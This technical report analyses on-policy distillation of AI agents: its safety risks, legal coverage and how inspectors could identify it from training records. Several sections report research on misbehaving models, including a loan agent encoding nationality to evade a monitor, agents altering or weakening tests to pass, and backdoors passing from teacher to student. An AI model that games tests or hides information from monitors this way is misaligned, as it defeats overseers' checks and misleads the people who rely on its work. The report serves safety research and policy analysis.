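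A training signal that judges only the current step can still teach a student behavior whose benefits come much later. A language model learns to predict one token at a time and still writes coherent paragraphs. If a teacher reads the whole file before editing because this prevents errors ten turns later, the student will learn to read the file too.

It is therefore unclear whether a distilled student meets the definition of a long-term planning agent. The student might reproduce a planner's choices by weighing their consequences, or it might have learned them as habits. The two kinds of student would behave alike on familiar tasks but could behave very differently on new ones. A developer who distills a planner presumably wants the student to plan, so the student may count as "designed" to do so, but the developer's intent doesn't establish how the student chooses.

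### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use a short horizon deliberately to make agents safer. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The trainer updates each action on

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Rewards from later steps do not count, which is equivalent to a discount of zero. The agent can still learn to act with foresight, but only where the foresight makes sense to the overseer.

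Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent can still gain from undeserved approval for its current action, so the method targets only *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action sets up a later one to earn an undeserved reward.

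One experiment by Farquhar and colleagues used invented loan applications and Gemini 1.5 Flash. On its first turn, the agent rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, and a second model penalized any mention of it. On its second turn, the agent saw only the rewritten text and accepted or rejected the applicant. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The agent would therefore score higher if it could convey the nationality in the rewritten text without the second model detecting it.

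The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to describe an English applicant's finances in more doubtful terms than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, then reject applications that sounded doubtful. It scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The MONA agent received the same rewards, but the reward for the loan decision did not count toward the rewrite. It scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. Both results held across five training runs.

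In a second experiment, closer to the work of a coding agent, the agent first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but wrote better code, as measured by tests it had not written.

A teacher score with a discount of zero is much like MONA's approval. It applies to one action, the trainer can compute it without seeing the consequences, and any foresight comes from the teacher. The horizon is even shorter, since a step in sampled-token distillation is a single token, while a step in MONA lasts until the environment responds.

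MONA and AggreVaTe differ in how they judge an action. MONA's approval has to reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on outcomes instead. They had a frozen model finish each loan application and used its result as the approval for the agent's rewrite. The hacking returned, with the agent again conveying the nationality through the tone of the summary and the frozen model detecting it. AggreVaTe has the same structure as this test, because it has a teacher finish the run and records the result.

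With a reward-trained teacher, outcomes influence the student less directly, through habits the teacher formed during its own training. If the ordinary loan agent were the teacher, it would give a high probability to doubtful wording for English applicants, and to rejecting applicants whose summaries sounded doubtful. A student could learn both parts of the scheme token by token without anyone scoring its loan decisions. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but nothing in the distillation update would prevent that result.

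MONA's safety also comes with a limitation that distillation avoids. Farquhar and colleagues expect that an agent trained with MONA would struggle to find anything like AlphaGo's Move 37, which top Go players at first took for a blunder. A student distilled from a teacher that plays such moves can learn them, because the teacher assigns them high probability. Distillation can therefore pass on strategies that no human overseer understands, which MONA is meant to exclude.

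### Is reverse KL "unhackable"?

A learned reward model can give high scores to behavior that nobody wants. Thinking Machines called reverse KL "unhackable" because it is low only when the student's behavior is likely under the teacher. Even if that were always true, the student could still learn bad behavior from the teacher.

Suppose reinforcement learning has taught the billing agent's teacher to change the total that the test expects, which is easier than fixing the rounding. The teacher gives this edit a probability of 0.6, compared with the student's 0.1. It gives an honest repair 0.3, compared with the student's 0.8. The scores are

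- log(0.6/0.1) = +1.79 for changing the test
- log(0.3/0.8) = −0.98 for the honest repair

so the student learns to change the test, even if nobody ever runs it.

Adding an outcome reward may not help. Like reward-gated distillation, the method in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) drops runs where the teacher's total score disagrees with the outcome reward. But a run in which the model altered the test passes, and the teacher also scores it highly, so the filter would keep it.

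The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds for behavior that the teacher avoids. When Cui and colleagues distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, the student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of its responses reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's responses reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive. Yet even before training, the teacher scored the student's overlong, repetitive responses higher than the student's other responses.

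A rough calculation shows how reverse KL can miss this. If the student hits the limit 99.4% of the time and the teacher 2.1% of the time, the reverse KL between their whole responses must be at least

0.994 × log(0.994/0.021) + 0.006 × log(0.006/0.979) ≈ 3.8

That is less than 0.0005 per token over about 8,000 tokens. The student can therefore nearly match its teacher at each token and still behave in a way the teacher almost never does.

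Cui and colleagues kept the same teacher but did not update the student on responses that reached the limit. This reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning the student on demonstrations first also helped.

### Staying close to a model that predicts people

In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty is also a safeguard, because it keeps the agent close to a base model that learned by predicting human text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use algorithmic information theory in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* to prove that this safeguard can fail for an advanced agent if the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. Current systems are too weak to fail in exactly the way the theory describes, but the researchers fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found signs that the result is relevant in practice.

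A good predictor has to allow for its own uncertainty, so in an unfamiliar situation it might give a 1% probability to an action that the trusted person would never take. An agent that always takes this action incurs a KL penalty of only log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 for that decision. If the reward is large enough, the agent will take the action despite the penalty. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues propose a different principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which is so far only a theoretical alternative.

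Their result concerns an agent that a reward pulls away from the trusted model, so it doesn't apply directly to plain distillation. In distillation, the optimum is the teacher itself, and the student gains nothing by going further. The result is more relevant when a developer adds an outcome reward to the teacher score, as Xiaomi does by default, or sets λ above 1 to push the student past its teacher. Both changes reward the student for departing from the teacher, and keeping the student close to the teacher may not be enough to limit the damage.

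Cohen, Hutter and colleagues assume that the policy being predicted is trustworthy. A specialist that learned from test results may not be, and a student that matches it more closely will have more of its faults.

### What passes on when the student writes the text

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether on-policy distillation passes misaligned behavior from a teacher to a student. They made each teacher by fine-tuning a well-behaved model on bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The student started as the same well-behaved model and trained on harmless prompts. A judge model then rated the student's answers to new questions. The researchers counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for being safe, truthful and helpful.

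For Llama-3.1-8B, 6.7% of answers were misaligned before distillation, compared with 83.3% for the teachers. The table gives the students' averages afterwards.

| Training | Who wrote the answers | Trained on varied prompts | Trained on math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Distillation with full distributions | Teacher | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 67.2% | 24.5% |

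With varied prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT did and nearly as much as off-policy distillation with full distributions. Many of those prompts asked for advice or criticism, where a bad teacher's preferences can show directly. The student's misalignment rate also more than tripled with math problems, which is more surprising because they leave little room for harmful advice.

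Askin and colleagues also tested whether the teacher had only reinforced the student's own occasional bad answers. Using Qwen3-14B, before each update they removed every answer that a judge model flagged as misaligned, which left 80% to 85% of the answers. The student became as misaligned as it did without the filter, so the teacher's probabilities on acceptable answers were enough to misalign it.

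Distillation from a well-behaved teacher also brought misaligned students back to nearly the original model's level of alignment. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this effect deliberately, with a copy of the student that is given a safety prompt as the teacher.

Distillation can also pass on hidden behavior that appears only under particular conditions. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that such behavior passed to students more strongly on-policy than under three off-policy methods. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that it could pass even from a teacher that otherwise seemed safe. Both groups deliberately planted the behavior. Song and Zheng caution that Luo and colleagues' attack also required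 tampering with the prompts, so it is not evidence that hidden behavior develops by itself.

A student can get worse even when its teacher is not bad. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used a model as its own teacher, adding a harmless message such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the teacher's prompt. After each update, the new model became the next teacher. The researchers trained on 20 harmful requests that the original model had refused or answered safely, then measured how often the model complied with 440 other unsafe requests.

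| Model and setup | Before | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, feedback from a friendly simulated user | 31% | up to 55% | up to 64% |
| Qwen3 14B, "Excellent", selected harmless requests | 31% | 53% | 83% |
| Phi-4 14B, "Excellent", selected harmless requests | 26% | 70% | 70% |

The simulated user accepted and even praised refusals. With the fixed message "I like Owls" and the harmful requests, Qwen3 reached 73% on-policy. Neither a message telling the model not to help nor training on randomly chosen harmless requests caused this deterioration. The harmless requests in the table came from a search for ones likely to cause it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also report the epoch with the highest combined score on two tests of unsafe behavior, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical result. Still, a developer who repeatedly distills an initially safe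 model into itself can't assume it will stay safe.

Planted behavior transferred more strongly with on-policy training, but self-distillation usually did more damage off-policy, so these studies don't show that either kind of training is generally riskier.

### What passes on when the teacher writes the text

Older evidence comes from *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in off-policy training. In one experiment, a teacher with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on them developed the same preference. Students can pick up misalignment in the same way. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes the theorem behind the effect. If the student and teacher share the same base model, one sufficiently small training step on any teacher output moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's.

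Skills as well as preferences can transfer this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then produced unrelated training data. The researchers removed every recognizable trace of the task from these data, but a student trained on them still acquired some of the skill.

According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the effect occurs mainly when the two models share a starting point, and only under low-rank training, which adjusts a model through a small set of added parameters. Askin and colleagues also used low-rank training and a shared starting model, so their results may not carry over to full fine-tuning or to unrelated models. A shared starting point is common in practice, though, since Xiaomi and others train specialists from the student's own checkpoint. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects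 Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of topics.

There is less evidence on models gaming tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini to train other models. Even after filtering, about 1.2% of the solutions exploited the grading instead of solving the problem. Training a student on such data gives it direct demonstrations of cheating. Askin and colleagues cite a study of production training in which removing the reward-hacking episodes did not remove the resulting misalignment.

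No published experiment seems to have tested whether on-policy distillation passes on test-gaming, or the pursuit of reward as a goal, in agents that act over many turns. The on-policy results above come from single-turn chat, and none of the teachers had learned its bad behavior from reward. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by training a coding agent with tests that are easy to cheat, distilling it into its own earlier checkpoint without running any tests, and counting how often the student cheats. Until someone does this, similar results in chat models make it reasonable to expect that a student would inherit a reward-trained agent's goals.

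### Would less reinforcement learning be safer?

AI safety researchers have argued on online forums about whether developers should limit or avoid reinforcement learning. Those who think they should point out that it reinforces any behavior that earns reward, including deception, and that it encourages planning ahead. A reward for the final answer may also teach a model to write reasoning that looks sensible but hides what led to the answer.

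One reply is that "reinforcement learning" is too broad a category to indicate much about risk, since with a suitable reward it can produce the same update as supervised learning. On this view, risk depends on how much freedom the training signal leaves the model. A simulated robot rewarded only for reaching a distant point might learn to walk, or it might exploit a flaw in the physics simulation to launch itself there. If it has to match recordings of a person walking at every time step, far fewer solutions are possible.

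By this standard, on-policy distillation looks fairly safe, because the teacher constrains the student at every token. But a participant in the debate objected that a developer could train one policy with reinforcement learning and then train another to imitate it, and it is hard to see why the imitator would be any safer. If a robot has learned to launch itself across the simulation, a robot that copies it will do the same.

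Another objection is that a useful agent has to know how to pursue a goal and judge its own abilities, however it learned to do so. Without reinforcement learning, a developer might need a larger and more intelligent base model to get equally useful work, and that model could be more dangerous. Some participants would rather have a weaker base model that reasons at length in readable text, even if producing one takes reinforcement learning. Others answer that developers should first decide what level of capability is too dangerous to reach by any method.

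For distillation, the answer depends largely on how the teacher was trained. A teacher that learned only from human demonstrations has no strategies found through reward to pass on to the student. If the teacher is a specialist trained with reward, it has already searched for such strategies and can pass them on, so leaving reward out of the student's training prevents only further search by the student.

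## Which definitions and legal texts would cover it?

A rule that limits agentic reinforcement learning needs to define it, and the wording can determine whether the rule covers a distilled student. This section uses the inspector's recipe as a fixed case, in which a student works through coding tasks in a live software environment. A teacher scores every token the student writes, each score counts only toward its own token, and the developer never uses a test result. None of the provisions that might apply uses the term "on-policy distillation", so coverage depends on how well their more general wording fits the recipe.

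### Two technical definitions

Sutton and Barto's textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal. The student in this case learns to map situations to actions, and its training is designed to increase a number, the teacher score. The definition covers this case if any number that training is designed to increase counts as a reward.

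Other passages in the book count against such a loose reading. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to convey what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. A teacher score conveys how, because it favors whatever the teacher would write. Sutton and Barto also name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two features that most distinguish reinforcement learning. The student does try its own actions, but no score counts toward an earlier action.

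The lack of delay doesn't settle the question, because the book also covers a simpler problem called *associative search*, in which the learner has to find a good action for each situation but an action affects only its immediate reward. Sutton and Barto place this problem between a single repeated choice and the full reinforcement learning problem. The coding student faces the full problem, because its edits change what it sees next, but it learns with an update rule for associative search.

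The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses "agentic" only for decision processes that have many steps and are *partially observable*, meaning that the agent sees only part of the environment's true state. In most earlier reinforcement learning on language models, the episode ends once the model has answered a single prompt. The billing agent fits the survey's description well, since it takes five turns and knows only the files it has opened.

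An inspector who used "multi-step" and "partially observable" as the test would therefore include the case. The same test would include DAgger-style training on software bugs, and even fine-tuning on recordings of an agent's work. These features distinguish agents from chatbots, but not reinforcement learning from imitation. The survey's formal model also has a reward function, so the inspector still has to decide whether a teacher score is a reward.

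### A definition that New York has repealed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally covered distilled models explicitly. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model counted as a "frontier model" if its developer had trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The original text defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

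If the teacher in the fixed case is a frontier model and the student costs enough, coverage depends on the word "supervised". The definition would easily cover a student that learns from the teacher's full distributions, as in GKD. The sampled-token update can be derived either as a supervised loss or as a policy gradient, so a developer that ran it with reinforcement learning code could have argued that the definition did not apply. The definition also required a "larger" teacher, so it would not have covered the student that Ma and colleagues distilled from specialists of the same size, whatever the update was called.

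This wording is no longer law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that does not define distillation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the dollar threshold.

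New York now defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. California's SB 53 has the same wording in the codified text published by Counsel Stack. The National Law Review gives SB 53's effective date as January 1, 2026.

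Because the list includes "other material modifications", a substantial distillation stage counts toward the compute total whether a lawyer calls it fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or neither. But the list covers only work on the student and the model it started from. A fairly cheap student could become a frontier model under New York's old definition because of its teacher, whereas under the current one it qualifies only if its own training reaches 10²⁶ operations.

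In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation. A small student with a very capable teacher could be such a model. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that SB 53 requires an annual review of its definition of "frontier model". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California relies on recommendations to the legislature to update its definitions, while New York's regulators can make rules directly.

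### How the European Union counts the teacher's work

The EU's AI Act also relies on computing power, and the European Commission (2025) has published guidelines on what to include. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

To apply them, suppose the student has 8 billion parameters and its developer pretrained it on 36 trillion tokens. The teacher has 32 billion parameters and the same pretraining data. The student makes 30,000 attempts at coding tasks, each with 50,000 tokens of its own text and the environment's replies, or 1.5 billion tokens in total. The Commission estimates training at 6 operations per parameter per token. Reading or writing a token without updating the model takes about 2 operations per parameter.

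| Work | Operations | Does it count toward the student's cumulative total? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Running the student on the tasks | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | Yes, as synthetic data, unless the data are public |
| Updating the student | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | Yes |
| Scoring by the teacher | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | Probably, since it contributes to the student's capabilities |
| Pretraining the teacher | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | No |

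The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. For private synthetic data, this includes samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, so discarding a student's failed runs would not lower the total. But training the model that judges the student does not count toward the threshold, because the guidelines explicitly exclude the computation used to train both "parent" models for distillation and reward models.

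In the fixed case, counting the teacher's pretraining would multiply the total by five. The exclusion also covers any reinforcement learning used to train the teacher, even if the student's coding skill came from it. On the most natural reading, the computation used to run the teacher counts, but it is very small by comparison.

The whole distillation stage takes 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 0.01% of the student's pretraining. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the stage would be too small to make a noticeable difference to the reported figure. The student already counts as a general-purpose model because its pretraining exceeds 10²³ operations. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still listed that threshold as current in July. The student's total compute remains well below 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact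 capabilities associated with "systemic risk" and its developer takes on further duties.

A company that distilled a teacher into another company's student usually would not have a provider's duties either. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. For this student, a third is 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which is 3,000 times what the distillation run used.

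The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it gives distillation as an example of why models are hard to tell apart. If one company builds both the teacher and the student, the student could belong to the lifecycle of its own pretraining run or to the teacher's. This would matter if the teacher's training compute were above 10²⁵ FLOP and the student's below. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its compute.

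In April, Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Dozens of models were about to pass the threshold. Raising it would reduce that number but leave the distilled student even further below it.

### Training limits and research limits in the MIRI draft

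Much lower thresholds appear in a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training runs above 10²³. A government would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance to a new international agency, the ISIA, and hand over all the training code. The agency could refuse the run, monitor it, ask for copies of the model along the way, or order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. If the agency neither answered nor announced an extension within 30 days, the run could go ahead.

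The term "post-training" suits the fixed case because it covers both distillation and reinforcement learning. But at 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, the distillation stage is about 50 times too small to require a report, and runs below 10²² need no approval. If a large developer used a student and a teacher with 200 billion parameters each, and the attempts came to 10 billion tokens, the total would be 2 × 10²² operations and the agency would receive the code.

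The related agreement by Scher and colleagues, also of MIRI, has the same thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. They chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and they warn that better algorithms and data will make models trained at any given scale more capable. Distillation adds to this problem because a developer that still had a model above the upper limit could use it as a teacher for students whose own post-training stayed below 10²². The agreement would preserve access to current AI applications, and Scher and colleagues list two existing models above 10²⁴, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴.

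The draft treaty's article on restricted research, also on If Anyone Builds It, instead covers improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would raise capabilities or make development more efficient. Further work on faster variants of distillation, such as TurnOPD, would probably qualify if developers used the method for frontier models. The agency would then classify the research as either controlled or banned. Running a known method doesn't improve it, so the treaty could ban research on a better version of on-policy distillation and still let developers run the existing version without oversight.

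### Capability and autonomy

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar in the US Congress that has not become law, would ban systems based on what they can do. It would prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Under the sponsors' summary, it makes no difference how a system acquired these abilities. The fixed case would fall under the ban if its student met either test. A student like the ones that solved about 30% of a set of software issues would not.

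The ban extends to systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the prohibited level. Because of distillation, that word could cover a very wide range of models. If a superintelligent teacher existed, a short training run might bring a capable but ordinary model up to the prohibited level, so the ban might cover the ordinary model even before that training took place. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and review processes in place. Whether the pause covered an 8-billion-parameter coding student would depend on the meaning of "advanced".

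Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated* proposes instead to limit how long agents may act on their own, "regardless of how they are developed". Osogami argues that training compute is a poor guide to agents that get much of their ability from computation at the time of use. He also expects agents that work out a plan slowly, then retrain a faster part of themselves to do similar tasks without planning. For such agents, training and use are hard to separate, and regulators would have to apply a rule about training methods continually.

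In its simplest form, his proposal treats any sequence of up to T actions as low-risk if sequences of up to T − 1 actions are already known to have very low risk. If experience had shown that sequences of up to 40 actions have very low risk, an agent could take 41. The billing agent takes five turns, so it would be well within the limit whether it had learned from a teacher or from test results.

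Osogami counts actions because developers can define them in advance and agents can observe them directly, whereas nobody can observe the full state of an open-ended environment. For a coding agent, though, the count depends on what counts as one action. The billing agent's fifth turn is one command that runs the tests and submits the change if they pass, but one command could also start a script that makes a thousand changes. His argument also assumes that people have already identified and excluded individually harmful actions, which is difficult when an action can be any command.

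### What each kind of rule responds to

We can compare the possible bases for a rule by changing one fact about the case and seeing which rules would then apply differently.

| Change to the fixed case | Rule on training method | Rule on computing power | Rule on capability | Rule on autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer adds test results to the update | The case is now clearly reinforcement learning | Almost no effect | Matters only if the student becomes capable enough | No effect |
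| The teacher is the same size but has had much more reinforcement learning | No effect on the student's status | No effect if the teacher's training is excluded | Matters only if the student becomes capable enough | No effect |
| The student makes 100 times as many attempts | No effect | The run passes 10²² operations | Matters only if the student becomes capable enough | No effect |
| The finished agent takes 1,000 steps unsupervised instead of 5 | No effect | No effect | No effect | The agent may exceed its limit |

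A rule on training method has the advantage of applying to small runs, before anyone knows how capable the student will be. If it covers only outcome reward, it doesn't cover the student in the fixed case, but it may still apply to the developer earlier, when the teacher learned from test results. It would not apply at that stage if the teacher is older than the rule or comes from a country that hasn't adopted it. A broader rule covering any student that acts in an environment and receives a numerical score would include the fixed case, along with a 0.6-billion-parameter model learning household chores in a text game.

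A compute threshold lets developers work out before a run whether the rule applies, and nobody has to decide what counts as reinforcement learning. It suits pretraining better than distillation, because capability and compute tend to rise together in pretraining. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would help, but a developer that downloads a teacher may not know how much compute was used to train it. The total would also be the same whether the student learned almost everything or almost nothing from its teacher.

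Only a rule on capability directly addresses what the student has learned from its teacher. But the evidence is available only after training, and an agent that recognizes a test may hide what it can do. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. A developer would therefore need to predict how much of the teacher's skill the student would learn, and in Xiaomi's pipeline that share varied widely between subjects.

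A limit on autonomous operation doesn't require predicting capability, and it also covers agents whose developers kept no usable training records. But people can still create the student, because the limit applies only to its use. If the developer releases the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can remove the step limit and run the same agent for as long as they like.

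## What would an inspector find in the records of a training run?

A rule on training method works only if an inspector can tell which method a developer used. Suppose three developers train the same student model on the same coding tasks. The first uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's stored trajectories, the second uses on-policy distillation (OPD), and the third rewards attempts that pass the tests. The SFT run would usually be easy to identify from its records. The other two runs can share nearly everything, including the program that runs them, so the inspector would have to check a few settings and the code that computes the update to tell them apart.

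| Record | SFT on stored trajectories | OPD | Outcome-reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment servers | Idle during training, because the teacher used them earlier | Busy throughout | Busy throughout |
| Student sampling | None, apart from evaluation | One or more attempts per task | Usually several attempts per task |
| Teacher scoring | None | Log-probabilities for the student's tokens | None, though a reference model may supply the same kind of numbers |
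| Reward or test code | Possibly a filter on the teacher's runs | Often present in the task files, but with no effect on the update | Runs after each attempt and returns a result |
| Advantage calculation | None | Teacher's log-probability minus the student's, or none if the trainer uses a direct loss | Reward minus a baseline, such as the group's average |
| Stored data | The teacher's tokens | The student's tokens, with log-probabilities from both models | The student's tokens and log-probabilities, with a reward for each attempt |

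The OPD column describes a run in which the teacher scores attempts as they arrive and the developer does not otherwise use test results.

### The same software for both

As Thinking Machines pointed out, changing one line can switch a program from reinforcement learning to distillation. In the company's pseudocode, the trainer saves the teacher scores as `advantages` and passes them to `importance_sampling`, the usual reinforcement learning loss.

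*On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning with SkyRL* (Tang, 2025) adds OPD to SkyRL without modifying its core library. The setting `trainer.ref.model.path`, which normally specifies the reference model, specifies the teacher instead. A short extension of the `RayPPOTrainer` class overwrites `rewards` with the teacher scores, and the advantage calculation passes them on unchanged. An inspector who searched this code for "reward" would find values computed entirely from the student's and teacher's probabilities.

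Other labels, including "reward model" and "environment", are just as unreliable. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, from the program slime, the trainer can contact the teacher through `--custom-rm-path` and `--rm-url`, which are settings meant for a reward model. Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.distillation* lists an environment class, `PromptOnlyEnv`, that supplies only prompts.

An inspector can't classify a run by the trainer's name either. Hugging Face's *Async Distillation* describes a trainer with the same architecture as the company's GRPO trainer. Hugging Face's *Generalized Knowledge Distillation Trainer* describes a wrapper around the company's SFT trainer, with a setting, `lmbda`, for the share of data that the student generates. Both trainers can train a student on its own output. SWIFT's *Knowledge Distillation* documents a single program that can use the teacher's signal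 as a direct loss, with `--rlhf_type gkd`, or as an advantage, with `--rlhf_type grpo` plus a teacher.

An inspector would learn more by checking whether test results have any weight in the update. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* describes a program in which a developer can set the task reward to zero and train on the teacher's signal alone. With a nonzero reward, the same process combines distillation with GRPO or PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that uses a separate "critic" model to estimate the baseline.

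In some programs, the outcome reward stays on unless the developer turns it off. Helwig's *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)* documents this for verl, a widely used trainer. Enabling distillation in verl leaves `use_task_rewards` at its default of `true`, so the student trains on both the distillation signal and the outcome reward. If a verl recipe mentions distillation but not that setting, the inspector should assume the run used the outcome reward unless the full configuration shows otherwise.

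Prime Intellect's documentation recommends turning off verification for agent tasks where running code or tools makes it expensive. AReaL's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the distillation code as part of the program's PPO component. In NVIDIA's *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation (MOPD)*, the developer starts the run with the script `run_grpo_nemo_gym.py` and selects a different advantage calculation.

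| Software | Settings for distillation alone | What the program does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect's trainer | `teacher_tau = 1.0`, `adv_tau = 0.0`, verification `enabled = false` | `adv_tau` defaults to 1.0, which keeps the outcome reward |
| verl | `use_task_rewards: false` | Adds the outcome-reward loss to the distillation loss |
| AReaL | `rl_loss_weight: 0` | The documented example uses 1.0, with a distillation weight of 0.005 |
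| NVIDIA's NeMo RL | `adv_estimator` set to `opd` | Computes GRPO's advantage from rewards |

Prime Intellect's trainer also has a setting, `type = "sft"`, in which the teacher writes the trajectories and the student learns to predict their tokens. A developer could therefore do all three kinds of training with one program labeled a reinforcement learning trainer.

### What the hardware would show

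Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RL in the Wild*, studied logs from reinforcement learning runs that their team had used to develop models. The two models they examined most closely had 235 billion parameters each and trained on 256 and 128 GPUs. They found a workload very different from other kinds of language-model training:

- One training step usually took minutes and sometimes more than an hour, compared with seconds in pretraining.
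- A run involved one to four models and at least eight stages, while pretraining involves one model and two stages.
- The length of the output was hard to predict. In mathematics, half the responses were longer than 8,388 tokens and a tenth were longer than 18,543.
- In an image-understanding task, training speed varied from 0.8 to 341 tokens per GPU per second, partly because some batches contained much shorter responses than others.

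These measurements cover reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, so applying them to OPD is an inference. An OPD run should share most of these features, because the student still has to write its attempts before the trainer can update it. An OPD run also needs at least two models and, for coding tasks, the same sandboxes. LMSYS found that the student's sampling used the most resources in its OPD pipeline, and that teacher scoring added to the load. In a post about using Miles for agents, LMSYS (2026) notes that agent trajectories vary widely in length and that each turn reuses most of the earlier context. Both should be true whatever the training signal.

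Fewer features of the records are unique to outcome scoring. Zhou, Hu and colleagues describe three common sources of reward: fixed rules, a trained reward model, and a stronger model acting as judge. A rule that scores coding tasks by running tests should leave extra activity in the sandbox at the end of each attempt. A reward model processes the student's text in a forward pass, much as a teacher does, so the two may be hard to tell apart from the outside.

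The number of attempts per prompt is limited evidence of whether a run used distillation or reinforcement learning. In the image-understanding task, the student made 16 attempts at each problem, while Hugging Face's asynchronous distillation trainer takes one per prompt. But Thinking Machines used four per prompt in its math experiments with OPD. Several attempts are therefore compatible with either method, while a single attempt counts against GRPO but not against PPO.

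Unfinished attempts could be more informative. If a developer routinely cut attempts off before the student submitted any code, the training signal for those attempts could have come from a teacher but not from tests of the final result.

If the teacher ran on a separate server, there would also be a record of the numbers it returned. Patiño, Rasul and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL*, calculate that full distributions for a 1,000-token response amount to about 150 million log-probabilities. In the billing agent's run, the student wrote 430 tokens. An outcome reward for that run is one number, while sampled-token distillation needs 430 numbers, comparing the teacher's eight most likely tokens at each position needs 3,440, and full distributions would need about 65 million.

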